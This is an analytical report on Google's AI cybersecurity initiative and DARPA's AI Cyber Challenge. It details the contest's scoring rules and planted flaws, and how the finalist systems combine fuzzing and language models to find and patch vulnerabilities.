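Google has also kept developing Magika. Version 1.0 recognizes more than 200 file types, and its core was rewritten in Rust, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. For rare formats with too few real examples, Google trained the tool on files that Gemini had translated from other formats. The new version processes nearly 1,000 files a second on a recent laptop. Version 1.0.3 of the Python package, listed on Google's *Magika Python Package* page, dates from May 2026. But according to the project page, Magika "is not an official Google project" and comes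 without support or warranty, so outsiders have no guarantee that the work will continue.

Magika is the initiative's clearest success, but Google had built it and was using it to protect Gmail users before announcing the initiative in Munich. The initiative's contribution was to release the tool publicly, which let abuse.ch and others use it and brought the project more than 100 problem reports and proposed changes from outsiders.

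Releasing a tool that already works has advantages. Google had tested Magika on an enormous number of files and has its own reasons to maintain it, whereas a grant-funded prototype often loses its developers when the money runs out. But Magika is poor evidence that a public program can create new defenses, because Google needed it for its own mail service and had already paid for it.

### Two million dollars for research

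The grants were new, and they are much harder to trace. Venables and Hansen said the $2 million would support researchers at institutions including the University of Chicago, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The research was to cover better ways of verifying code, the use of AI in attacks and countermeasures, and language models that are harder to attack. Venables and Hansen didn't name any researchers or projects, or say how the money would be split between grants and "strategic partnerships." Less than two weeks later, Venables and Snyder described the same money as "millions of dollars in new research grants."

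Without names or titles, readers cannot confidently tie any paper or tool to the fund. All three universities have large computer science departments that would publish on these subjects anyway, and an acknowledgment of Google in a paper may refer to another of the company's programs. Google published no outcomes by which to judge the grants, though they may well have paid for good research.

Google does publish such details for a separate program, the Academic Research Award Program, listing each recipient's name, university and project title. The recipients include David Wagner of Berkeley, whose laboratory also received an OpenAI grant, and two researchers from Carnegie Mellon. The $2 million did not fund these projects, but a similar list for the 2024 grants would have taken Google very little effort.

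### Seventeen startups

The startups are easier to trace because Google named them all in *17 startups using AI to change the future of cybersecurity*. They came from nine countries and received three months of workshops, mentoring and access to Google's tools, starting in Munich on February 15. Some worked on the problems the initiative was meant to address. Patchstack, in Estonia, finds vulnerabilities in open-source software and helps developers fix them, and Gomboc.ai, in New York, automatically corrects unsafe cloud settings. Others did work less closely related to those problems. Quantum Dice generates random numbers from the behavior of light, and HACKERverse runs a marketplace where companies can try security products.

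Google designed the training to help companies grow. In *Calling all AI cybersecurity startups*, it promised applicants more customers, more revenue and expansion abroad. It measured the first group's success in similar terms. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google's latest startup growth academy aims to boost AI in cybersecurity* (2024), the founders rated the program 4.7 out of 5, and the 15 companies received more than 60 hours of individual mentoring, or a little over four hours each. That much mentoring is unlikely to produce a new defense, though it might help a founder plan a sale.

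Eight months after the program began, *How these cybersecurity founders are tackling new threats* (Benjumea, 2024) described five of the 17 startups. LetsData, which looks for disinformation campaigns, said use of its product had tripled over the year and partly credited the program. ShareID, which compares official identity documents with facial scans, had the most visible deployment. Benjumea, who runs Google's startup programs in the region, wrote that it had streamlined identity checks for 12 million people attending the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. ShareID's customers included France's Interior Ministry.

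These products are in use, but it is hard to tell what Google's training contributed to them. For the next group, Google required startups to have "demonstrated traction (funding, users, revenue)" before they applied, and companies like that often grow without help. Benjumea's article is also promotional and covers fewer than a third of the participants. Four of its five profiles mention the startup using Google's cloud services or security data, which is a benefit to Google.

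Google later trained a third group of 16 startups, this time for a year. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google backs 33 cybersecurity startups in AI shift* that by July 2026 Google had chosen 33 startups for a newer program built around Gemini.

### What Google asked of governments

In its white paper, Google asked governments to let companies train models on publicly available data. It argued that attackers would ignore a ban, so only defenders would lose the data. It also opposed letting people opt out of AI security checks, because one compromised account can endanger everyone else on the network. Google wanted governments to make it easier for power companies, public agencies and other frequent targets to buy AI defenses, instead of restricting AI in high-risk systems. It accepted that people must be able to audit and stop autonomous defenses, but wanted the amount of human supervision to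 depend on the risk.

The arguments are reasonable, but Google would profit if governments accepted them. It trains its commercial models on public data and sells AI security through its cloud business. Snyder, Google's head of security policy, wrote that organizations using cloud services would benefit most, and that similar gains on an organization's own computers were "very unlikely."

Magika supports one of these claims and weakens another. Google trained it partly on public files from GitHub, which a broad ban on public training data might have prevented. But the tool runs on an ordinary laptop without a cloud service, and its first version took only a week to train on one graphics card. Snyder may be right about large language models, which need far more computing power, but some useful AI defenses are small enough for an organization to run by itself.

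## How DARPA's competition was run and scored

DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, also had teams build systems that worked without human help, but those systems attacked and defended compiled programs on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. Zhang and colleagues describe AIxCC as its successor, with two main changes. AIxCC used the source code of real open-source projects, and it gave teams access to language models, which were not available in 2016. *Hacking Without Humans*, written by the earlier contest's organizers, explains that they ruled out expert judgment in scoring because nobody could have checked so many submissions by hand. AIxCC also relied mainly on automatic checks, but its organizers could review submissions by hand after a round.

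### From 42 entrants to seven finalists

DARPA announced AIxCC on August 9, 2023. NBC Los Angeles reported that DARPA planned a qualifying event in the spring, a semifinal for up to 20 teams, and $2 million each for as many as five of them. By March 2024, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) let every registered team compete in the semifinal and offered seven prizes there instead of five.

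Teams could enter through two tracks. The Open Track was free and open to any team with at least one US citizen or permanent resident. Each team had to describe its approach in a paper, which DARPA did not score. On the Small Business Track, which replaced the planned Funded Track in December 2023, American small businesses first submitted a one-page abstract and up to 20 pages on their proposed system, and government judges chose seven winners. Evidence that the idea was feasible counted for 35% of the score, the technical plan for another 35%, and the strategy for releasing the code for 10%. Companies that did not win could still compete on the Open Track, and DARPA scored all teams by the same rules from the semifinal on.

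The health research agency ARPA-H joined the competition in March 2024 and pushed for it to include software that hospitals depend on. Three of the 24 projects in the final handle medical images or records: dcm4che, Dicoogle and Healthcare Data Harmonization. But by Zhang and colleagues' count, none of the three contained a planted flaw, so a system could earn points for finding or repairing flaws in them only if it discovered a real one. The final therefore tested medical software less than ARPA-H's involvement might suggest, although hospitals also use many of the general-purpose libraries in the contest.

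In August 2024, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, DARPA tested nearly 40 systems from the 42 entrants. It ran them on altered copies of the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, wrote that the organizers had planted 59. The systems also found one real bug in SQLite.

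The seven highest-scoring teams advanced to the final, for which DARPA corrected two faults in the design. In the semifinal, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had first found the flaw itself, which penalized systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, a system could submit a patch without its own proof of the flaw, and the organizers tested the patch against inputs from all the teams. The semifinal projects also each had their own setup, which took teams a lot of engineering to support. lkmidas recalls that 42-b3yond-6ug's system scored nothing on one or two of the five projects because it hit errors while building them. The final used only projects that work with OSS-Fuzz, whose standard build files spared teams much of this work.

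According to lkmidas, the organizers had hoped to cover many programming languages, but limited the semifinal to C, Java and the Linux kernel and then dropped the kernel. The finalists had three unscored practice rounds between April and June 2025, and the scored round opened on June 26. DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on August 8.

### How the prizes add up

| Stage | Prizes | Total |
|---|---|---|
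| Small Business Track, March 2024 | 7 × $1 million | $7 million |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 7 × $2 million | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
| All stages | | $29.5 million |

MeriTalk reports that prizes totaled $18.5 million at launch, which matches five semifinal prizes plus the $8.5 million for the final. The $11 million increase equals the combined value of two more semifinal prizes and the seven small-business awards.

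DARPA paid out $21 million, or 71% of the prize money, before the final. A quarter of the total went to winners of the writing contest, before any system had run. These awards worked much like OpenAI's grants, though DARPA called them prizes. 42-b3yond-6ug won at both early stages, so it had earned $3 million before the final.

Finalists had two weeks after the final to publish both their semifinal and final systems as open source. If a team did not, DARPA could release the code itself. The requirement covered any AI models a team had trained, but not outside commercial products or technology that existed before the contest. The released systems depend heavily on commercial language models, so users have to pay for those models or replace them. The requirement did not apply to the small-business awards, so a company that went no further could keep its $1 million without releasing its code.

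### Forty-eight challenges in 143 hours

The scored round consisted of 48 challenges based on 24 real projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The projects ranged from libexif, a photo-metadata library with 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyzer Wireshark, with 4.9 million. The organizers reported 70 planted flaws when they announced the winners, and later corrected the number to 63.

The challenges imitated two situations in software development. In the 16 full-scan challenges, a system searched a whole codebase, as a project might before releasing a new version. In the 32 delta-scan challenges, it received the code and a proposed change, as a maintainer does when a contributor submits work. Only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. For instance, an old flaw in a disabled feature would count if the change enabled that feature.

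During some challenges, the organizers also sent a report like those a static analyzer produces. A static analyzer is a tool that examines code without running it. The system had to decide whether the reported flaw was real. Eight of the 13 reports were correct and five were false alarms.

The round lasted about 143 hours, or almost six days, and nobody could step in if a system failed. DARPA closed the teams' access to their cloud accounts when the round opened and restricted the systems' use of the internet. It also capped each team's spending on computing and on language models, and ignored anything a system submitted after passing either limit.

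### Why the organizers planted flaws

Language models learn from public code and vulnerability reports, so a model that has read about an old flaw in curl and its repair may simply remember the answer. To avoid this, the organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, drawing on past flaws in real software. Zhang and colleagues add that a few of the 63 were genuine, previously unknown flaws the organizers found while preparing the challenges.

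Because the organizers planted the flaws, they could also count how many the systems missed, which is impossible when nobody knows how many exist. But planting flaws only partly prevented the models from relying on memory, since they had probably seen much of the surrounding code and many flaws of the same kinds.

Planting flaws made the test less realistic. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, examined the flaws planted in his project and wrote in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that the organizers wanted to give teams "actual and perhaps even realistic flaws." Some were plainly artificial. The organizers planted backdoors in curl, in the system-management software systemd and in the archive library Commons Compress. These backdoors were labeled with the word "flag," as in a hacking game, and a competing system could repair them by deleting the marked code. Another flaw in curl involved AES encryption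 followed by Base64 encoding, which made it hard to build an input that would trigger it. Real code can contain flaws like this, but ordinary programming mistakes are seldom hidden behind encryption.

Unlike real flaws, planted ones can also be found by comparing the altered program with its public version. DARPA banned such comparisons, along with attempts to recognize the organizers' programming style. The size of a change could also have helped competitors guess whether it contained a planted flaw, since changes with planted flaws ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without any ran from about 3,200 to more than a million.

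The organizers also awarded points for finding flaws that nobody had planted, and seven of the 24 projects contained no planted flaws.

### Points, deadlines and accuracy

The rules are in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). A system could submit four kinds of work in each challenge.

| Submission | Points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that reliably crashes the program |
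| Patch | 3 to 6 | The program still builds and passes its tests, and the flaw is gone |
| Judgment on a static-analysis report | 0.5 to 1 | Correctly calling the report true or false |
| Bundle | Up to 7, or a deduction | Correctly linking a proof, patch or report that concern the same flaw |

The first three lose value with time, from full points at the start to half at the deadline:

time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

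For a judgment, the clock starts when the organizers send the report.

A patch earned points only if it stopped every collected input that triggered the flaw. The organizers gathered these inputs from all seven teams and from their own answer key. *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), by the finalist team Trail of Bits, explains that the rule is needed because a poor patch may block one input but leave the underlying mistake in place, so that a slightly different input still triggers the flaw.

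A correct bundle earns half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for linking them to a static-analysis report. A proof is worth at most 2 points and a patch at most 6, so the maximum bundle score is 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7, but DARPA's formula removes the 3-point bonus from any bundle with a wrong link, so the largest possible deduction is 4.

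DARPA added up the points for a challenge and multiplied the sum by an accuracy multiplier:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. The penalty was small for occasional errors and large for frequent ones.

| Accurate submissions | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% |

A system's accuracy fell if it submitted an input that caused no crash, a patch that did not work, an incorrect bundle, or a second patch for a flaw it had already fixed. A second proof of the same flaw did not affect accuracy, but DARPA scored only the latest one, so the system lost points for the delay. DARPA did not count a patch as inaccurate if the program built correctly but failed its functional tests, because developers normally revise their patches after seeing test results.

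### One challenge, from submission to score

Suppose a system has 12 hours for a challenge. After three hours, it finds an input that crashes the program. An hour later, the organizers send a static-analysis report about the same flaw. At six hours, the system submits a patch and correctly judges the report to be true. It then links the input, the patch and the report in a bundle.

| Submission | Calculation | Points |
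|---|---|---|
| Proof | 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) | 1.75 |
| Patch | 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) | 4.5 |
| Judgment | 1 × (0.5 + 6/16) | 0.875 |
| Bundle | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) + 3 | 6.125 |
| Sum | | 13.25 |

The system has also submitted one input that caused no crash and three patches that failed to remove the flaw. So four of its eight submissions are accurate, and the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375. The final score is 13.25 × 0.9375, or about 12.4 points.

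If another team has found a different input that triggers the same flaw and still crashes the patched program, the patch earns nothing. The bundle also becomes incorrect, which deducts half the value of the proof, or 0.875 points. Before the multiplier, the system has 1.75 + 0.875 − 0.875 = 1.75 points. Only two of its eight submissions are now accurate, so the multiplier falls to about 0.68 and the final score to 1.2, about 90% lower than with a complete patch.

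### What the scoring rewarded

DARPA designed the scoring for the maintainers of open-source projects and their contributors. Zhang and colleagues explain that the points reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save. A proof shows that a problem exists, but the developer still has to fix it. A working patch saves much more effort, so it earns three times as many points. Bundles can earn the most because they save the developer from working out which crash, patch and warning belong together, though a wrong link would waste time.

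The accuracy rule serves the same purpose less well. A system that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points, but a volunteer maintainer who received one bad report for every good one might soon stop reading them. Zhang and colleagues say the organizers wanted to leave room for experiments, which makes sense in a contest where mistakes waste nobody's time. However, a high score does not show that a maintainer would tolerate the system's error rate.

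Teams also spent engineering time adapting to the scoring rules that they could have spent finding and repairing flaws. DARPA issued its final rules on duplicates on June 6, 2025, 20 days before the scored round. lkmidas writes that 42-b3yond-6ug then added two components to compare patches and choose which to submit, with little time to test them. Removing duplicates also helps maintainers, but the late change favored teams that could adapt quickly.

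### What the scoring left out

Maintainers need to understand a report before acting on it, but systems earned no points for attaching written explanations or producing their own static-analysis reports. DARPA planned to consider both for separate honors, along with efficient use of resources and patches that did not slow the program down. According to Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), an early draft of the semifinal scoring gave a small bonus to patches that passed a linter, a tool that checks code for style and common errors. The formula for the final has no such bonus.

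Every scored challenge also came with instructions for building the program and at least one harness for feeding it inputs, preparation that many projects have never done. The organizers included five more challenges without harnesses, but these were voluntary and unscored, and had no budget of their own. A project with an unusual build process would need to do this preparation first or find a system that could. Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and handling arbitrary build systems as goals for future contests.

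Patches could also earn full points and still be wrong in ways the tests did not cover. The formula relied only on functional tests to measure whether a patch preserved everything the program was supposed to do. DARPA banned obvious tricks, such as fixing a memory error by removing every instruction that frees memory, and planned further reviews after the round.

For every project, DARPA counted as a vulnerability any flaw that let an input crash the program through a supplied harness. Crashes included alarms from sanitizers, tools that stop a program when it does something dangerous, so the contest also covered flaws such as command injection, where an attacker's input runs as a command. lkmidas notes that running too long or using too much memory also counted. A project's maintainers may regard some of these as ordinary bugs, particularly if an attacker has no realistic way to supply the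 input. They may also consider a missing permission check a serious vulnerability, but it would have earned nothing in the contest because it causes no crash.

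## How the competing systems find and repair vulnerabilities

A cyber reasoning system works in stages, each passing its results to the next. The seven finalists in DARPA's contest used roughly the same stages but divided the work between conventional tools and language models very differently.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Building the target | Source code, build files, harnesses | Programs ready for fuzzing |
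| Fuzzing | Those programs and some starting inputs | Inputs that cause a crash |
| Reading the code | Source code, and any proposed change | Suspect places, and inputs meant to trigger them |
| Removing duplicates | All the crashes | One proof of vulnerability for each flaw |
| Finding the root cause | A proof and its crash report | The faulty lines and an explanation |
| Writing a patch | The explanation and the surrounding code | A proposed repair |
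| Rebuilding and testing | The repair, the proofs and the project's tests | A patch that passes, or errors to learn from |
| Linking | Proofs and patches | Pairs that concern the same flaw |

Five flaws that DARPA's organizers planted in Shadowsocks-libev show how the stages depend on each other. Shadowsocks-libev is a proxy program, written in C, that people use to get around internet censorship. The flaws are in a large function that reads JSON, a common text format for settings and data. All five are heap buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes beyond the end of a block of memory it has reserved.

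Three of the flaws involve JSON's fixed words: true, false and null. When the function reaches the "t" of "true," it should check that at least four characters remain before it reads the word. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) shows that the planted check required only three, so the function could read past the end of the data. The checks for "false" and "null" had the same kind of mistake. Changing one number in each check repairs it.

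### Building the target

The system first compiles each harness separately with each of several sanitizers, which catch dangerous behavior, so the number of programs grows quickly. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Dropbear, a remote-login program whose 17 harnesses and three sanitizers produce more than 50 fuzzing programs.

Shadowsocks is easy to build because it has only 19,000 lines of code and one harness. Wireshark, the network analyzer, has 47 harnesses that compile to about 21 gigabytes each, or roughly a terabyte in total, which is enough to fill the disk of a machine that wasn't set up for a build that large.

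A system can also miss a flaw by using the wrong sanitizer. In the video decoder dav1d, the organizers planted an integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it. The most common sanitizer detects memory errors but not this kind of flaw. Several teams included the right sanitizer, but Zhang and colleagues found that only Buttercup, the system built by Trail of Bits, handled the flaw correctly.

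Some failures came from ordinary engineering problems. A link to a missing file in the system-management software systemd stopped the patching component of Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, during startup, and three planted flaws went unpatched. Team Atlanta also describes a rule that kept Atlantis from patching any file with "fuzz" in its path, because such files were normally harnesses. Hours before the submission deadline, the team noticed that the organizers' test projects had "ossfuzz" in their names. If the scored projects had been named the same way, the rule would have blocked every patch. The scored projects turned out to be named differently, which the team could not have known in advance.

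Engineers can fix each of these problems once they know about it, but an autonomous system will always run into some they didn't expect. A language model might be able to read an unfamiliar build error and work around it. Zhang and colleagues note that no team tried using models to make this part of the pipeline more robust.

### Fuzzing with a model's suggestions

A modern fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and makes further small changes to them. Its progress therefore depends heavily on the inputs it starts with. Five teams collected starting inputs from public sources before the contest and matched them to harnesses during it.

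Six of the seven systems also used language models to write starting inputs. The model read the harness, inferred the input format and produced examples. Four systems prompted the model again when the fuzzer couldn't satisfy a condition. The models usually wrote a short Python program to create the input, presumably because a program can calculate lengths and checksums more reliably than a model can.

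Artiphishell, built by the team Shellphish, also used models to write grammars. A grammar formally describes which inputs are valid, and a fuzzer can use it to generate any number of them. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the teams, explains that a component named Grammar Guy kept revising these grammars to reach code the fuzzer had missed. Artiphishell was also the only system in which a model added notes to the program's code to mark which internal states the fuzzer should explore.

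Only Atlantis used concolic execution, which tracks the conditions an input must meet to take a particular path through the program and then solves them mathematically. Team Atlanta had hoped to use existing tools, but found that even the best needed substantial work before they could handle large programs.

The shadowsocks overflows are easy at this stage because an ordinary fuzzer can trigger them. The organizers meant them to test patching and the removal of duplicates.

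### Reading the code for suspect places

A language model can also look for a flaw directly. FuzzingBrain's simplest strategy gives a model the proposed code change and the harness, then prompts it to write a program that creates an input to trigger the flaw. The system runs the result. If nothing crashes, it sends the model the program's output and a summary of which code ran, then prompts it to try again. After five failures it switches to the next of five models, and by default it stops after 30 minutes. A more advanced strategy requests five inputs at a time and goes through common types of flaw one by one.

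When there is no code change to guide the search, FuzzingBrain uses conventional analysis to list the functions that a harness can reach, which typically cuts thousands of functions to a manageable number. Models then rank the remaining functions by how likely they are to contain a flaw.

RoboDuck, built by the security company Theori, starts with a long list of possible bugs from language models and Infer, a conventional static analyzer. It measures confidence using the probabilities that a model assigns to its own answers, which takes little computation, then has agents investigate the likeliest candidates. An agent is a model that can repeatedly choose a tool, such as a code search or a debugger, and act on the result. In RoboDuck, Atlantis and Artiphishell, one agent looks for an input that reaches the suspect code and another alters the input until the flaw appears.

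Five systems passed the inputs their models wrote to trigger flaws, including failed ones, to the fuzzer. An input that almost reaches a flaw is a good starting point for the fuzzer's small random changes. FuzzingBrain kept these inputs in a folder that the models and the fuzzer shared, and deleted them after ten minutes to limit the folder's size.

Running the program rules out most of the flaws a model wrongly reports, but it can also miss real ones. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only the second time the program processed the input. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran it only once discarded valid proofs.

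### What models add to fuzzing, and where they fail

To separate the two contributions, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on every harness that led to a planted flaw. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the experiment three times.

| Language | Planted flaws | Triggered by ordinary fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Java | 23 | 4 (17%) |
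| Both | 63 | 34 (54%) |

The Java programs were harder partly because many accept only highly structured input, such as XML documents, which random changes usually make invalid. Many of the Java flaws also made the program run endlessly or use up its memory, and fuzzers handle both problems badly. The starting inputs that OSS-Fuzz supplies for Java were also poorer.

The competing systems triggered 22 flaws that the ordinary fuzzer had missed. Fifteen were in challenges that gave the system a code change to check. This task suits a language model, which can read a few hundred changed lines and work out what input would expose a mistake in them. Some of these flaws were in functions that the program called indirectly, so reaching the faulty code also required some reasoning.

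Models also helped produce inputs in the right format. Triggering one flaw in curl required a message in which every field includes its own type and length. Another flaw, in the document library PDFBox, required a PDF containing a particular kind of form. A fuzzer could change bytes for days without producing either, but a model can learn the rules from the code that reads the format.

In other cases, the input had to satisfy a logical condition, such as matching a text pattern or remaining harmful after the program decompressed it. These conditions give a fuzzer almost no sign of progress, because an input that nearly satisfies them fails in the same way as one that isn't close. A model can work backward from the condition to an input that satisfies it.

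The evidence that language models were responsible for the systems' success in finding flaws is good but indirect. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain consisted mostly of basic fuzzing plus language models, and all three triggered flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Atlantis and BugBuster, the system built by 42-b3yond-6ug, also used conventional methods to steer their fuzzers toward chosen parts of the code, but in code changes this didn't lead them to any flaws that the other systems missed. The most direct test would be to rerun the systems with the models switched off, but nobody has done this.

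The models failed at long chains of exact calculation. The fuzzer and all seven systems missed two flaws in curl, one behind AES encryption and Base64 encoding and the other behind a series of operations on individual bits. If a model makes a small error in one step, it gets every later step wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest having the model check its work with conventional tools, which could do this arithmetic exactly.

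Endless loops hindered both methods. A single PDFBox harness could reach six planted flaws, four that made the program run too long and two that used up its memory. Once the fuzzer found an easy way to trigger one endless loop, it kept triggering that loop and never reached the code beyond it. A system could have repaired the first loop in its own copy of PDFBox and continued fuzzing, but none tried this.

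### Five flaws or one?

Fuzzers trigger the same flaw repeatedly. Of the 122 proofs that Team Atlanta recovered from Atlantis's results, 99 triggered planted flaws, but they covered only 33 different flaws. A system therefore has to group its crashes by flaw, usually by comparing where in the program they happened.

The five shadowsocks overflows show how grouping crashes can go wrong. All five happen in the same function and produce crash reports that differ only in the line number. Systems that grouped crashes by function or by general similarity treated them as one flaw and lost the chance to earn points for the other four. Grouping by exact line would have separated them, but it would also split a single flaw that crashes the program in several places.

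FuzzingBrain tried to avoid both mistakes. It treated crashes as duplicates if they occurred on the same line, then showed any remaining pairs to three language models and merged a pair if at least two models classified them as the same. This second step could merge crashes that one flaw causes on different lines, but the reports for the shadowsocks overflows are so similar that the models could easily have merged those too.

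Atlantis used its existing patches to identify duplicate crashes before starting new repairs. When a new crash arrived, it ran the input on the versions of the program it had already patched. If an existing patch stopped the crash, Atlantis assumed that both crashes had the same cause and didn't write another patch. This is a better test than comparing crash reports because it checks whether one repair fixes both crashes. But a patch that disables an entire feature stops many unrelated crashes, so the test would wrongly count them as duplicates.

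In shadowsocks, Atlantis triggered only the overflow in the check for "true," but its patch also corrected the checks for "false" and "null." The organizers counted these as three repaired flaws, while Atlantis's own method treated them as one. Kim, Min and colleagues conclude that any rule for deciding when two flaws are the same is highly subjective. The choice of rule matters a great deal to anyone comparing tools by the number of flaws they find or repair. A maintainer would probably not care, because one patch that repairs all three checks is easier to review than three separate ones.

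Duplicate proofs only wasted time, so all seven systems submitted new proofs as soon as they had them. Duplicate patches lowered a system's accuracy, so Atlantis, Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop every known proof. FuzzingBrain used simpler rules, such as discarding patches with nearly identical text and submitting no more than five for any one flaw.

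### From a crash to a patch

A crash report shows where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake that caused the failure. In the shadowsocks overflows, the crash happens on the line with the faulty check. In other cases, one function damages memory and another crashes much later when it uses that memory. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell each had a separate component to find the root cause before patching began. Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell could also compare several proofs of the same flaw.

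A crash report can point to the wrong file. The networking library Mongoose combines its source files into one large file before compiling, but markers in the code make crash reports refer to the original files. When Zhang and colleagues tested two general patching agents on Mongoose, the agents edited the original files instead of the combined file that the compiler used.

Endless loops are difficult here too, because a program that never stops often leaves no record of where it was. For Java programs, Atlantis reran the input and recorded the program's position 30 times. If the same few lines kept appearing, the loop was probably there. Still, no system patched any of the endless loops in PDFBox. The test agents often just limited the number of repetitions, which stops the crash without correcting the mistake that keeps the loop running.

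*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) lists what a patching system received for flaws introduced by a code change: the full source code, a proof of the flaw, the harness, the project's tests and the change itself. Every system also let its models search the code for related functions. FuzzingBrain then had its model rewrite whole functions and used ordinary software to identify the changed lines. This avoids the common problem of a model proposing a sensible change but formatting the patch file incorrectly.

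Three systems patched shadowsocks overflows that they had never triggered, although two of them normally wrote patches only for flaws they had proved. This is probably because their models read the whole function. A model given code with one faulty check can detect the same mistake a few lines further down, whereas a fuzzer detects a flaw only by triggering it.

RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse deliberately wrote some patches without a proof. This makes sense for flaws that are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. When FuzzingBrain had no code change to examine, it had a model score every reachable function from 1 to 10 and tried to repair up to five that scored at least 7. All three held these patches back for a while in case a proof turned up. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline. Atlantis could also write patches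 without a proof, but Team Atlanta switched the feature off because wrong patches would have lowered its accuracy.

### Rebuilding and testing

The system applies the patch, compiles the program, reruns the proof and, in most cases, runs the project's own tests. If any step fails, it sends the error back to the model for another attempt. Several systems used only one or a few proofs in this loop to save time, then checked the finished patch against more proofs before submitting it.

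Rebuilding a program to check a patch can be slow. Team Atlanta reports that checking one patch for the web server Nginx took more than ten minutes, which limited how many patching agents it was worth running. Atlantis saved and reused the parts of a program that a patch hadn't changed, which cut build time by 55% across a test set of C projects. Wireshark still took too long to build. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and the build used up most of that time in one case, so the agents failed to repair a flaw that they solved easily in a later test.

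A patch can pass every check and still be wrong. Kim, Min and colleagues describe one that Atlantis wrote for a Java program that crashed while reading JSON. It catches the error and returns nothing, which stops the crash but leaves the faulty code in place. Atlantis made this kind of mistake far more often on flaws that nobody had planted, where 10 of its 14 patches were wrong. The researchers attribute this to the lack of tests designed for those flaws.

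Even the simple shadowsocks overflows could lead to a bad patch. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one of the test agents stopped a crash caused by an overflow but added a stray instruction that made part of the function unreachable. The patched program compiled, no longer crashed on the proof and passed its tests, so the researchers found the error only by reading the code.

The teams used further checks to catch such patches. Artiphishell fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, which can expose an incomplete repair. It also used a model to judge whether the patch fixed the flaw or merely hid it, and Atlantis used one to judge whether the patch dealt with the root cause. These checks probably help, but a model that made a mistake about the program when writing the patch may repeat it when reviewing the patch.

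### Linking proof and patch

Linking patches to proofs is the simplest stage, because most patches start from a proof and the system only has to record which one. FuzzingBrain labeled each flaw with the location of its first crash and attached later patches to that label. Patches made without a proof are harder to link. If a proof turned up later, RoboDuck linked it to the patch, but FuzzingBrain didn't.

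The systems also had to connect their results with the organizers' static-analysis reports. Atlantis and Buttercup accepted a report only if it matched a flaw they had already triggered. This was cautious, but it meant they could never identify a false report, since failing to trigger a flaw doesn't show that it isn't there. Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse used language models to judge the reports, which let them reject false ones but risked misjudging some.

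### Seven designs

The table summarizes how each system used language models, based on Zhang and colleagues' study of the code.

| System and team | Models look for suspect code | Models write triggering inputs | Patches without a proof | How it writes patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | Yes | Yes | No | Eight independent agents |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | No | Yes | No | Four agents in a fixed order |
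| RoboDuck (Theori) | Yes | Yes | Yes | One agent, which can question another about the code |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many variations on one simple agent |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | Yes | Yes | No | One free-ranging agent and one more limited patcher |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | No | No | No | One agent with 16 combinations of settings |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | Yes | No | Yes | Cheaper models first, then more expensive ones |

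BugBuster relied most on conventional fuzzing. Its designers used language models to suggest starting inputs and write patches, and they simplified the methods they borrowed from academic research. It earned the second-most points for proofs, so conventional tools were still very effective at finding the kinds of flaws in this contest, especially in C.

Lacrosse updated a system that was almost ten years old. A central scheduler written in Lisp assigned tasks to fuzzers and to several language models, which ran in parallel or replaced each other when one failed. The models voted on which suspected flaws were worth pursuing. Lacrosse had only one scheduler, and when it ran out of memory during the final, the whole system stopped working.

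Buttercup's designers wanted to use conventional analysis wherever it worked well, as they explained in Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. They broke the work into small, fixed steps and gave language models only the steps that older tools did badly. Since each step was simple, they could use mid-priced models and avoid reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and usually cost more. Trail of Bits (2025) says Buttercup made more than 100,000 requests to models and submitted the largest patch in the contest, at over 300 lines. So the fixed steps didn't limit it to trivial repairs, although length is a poor measure of a patch's quality. Team Atlanta found that small models often did better than large ones on its tasks.

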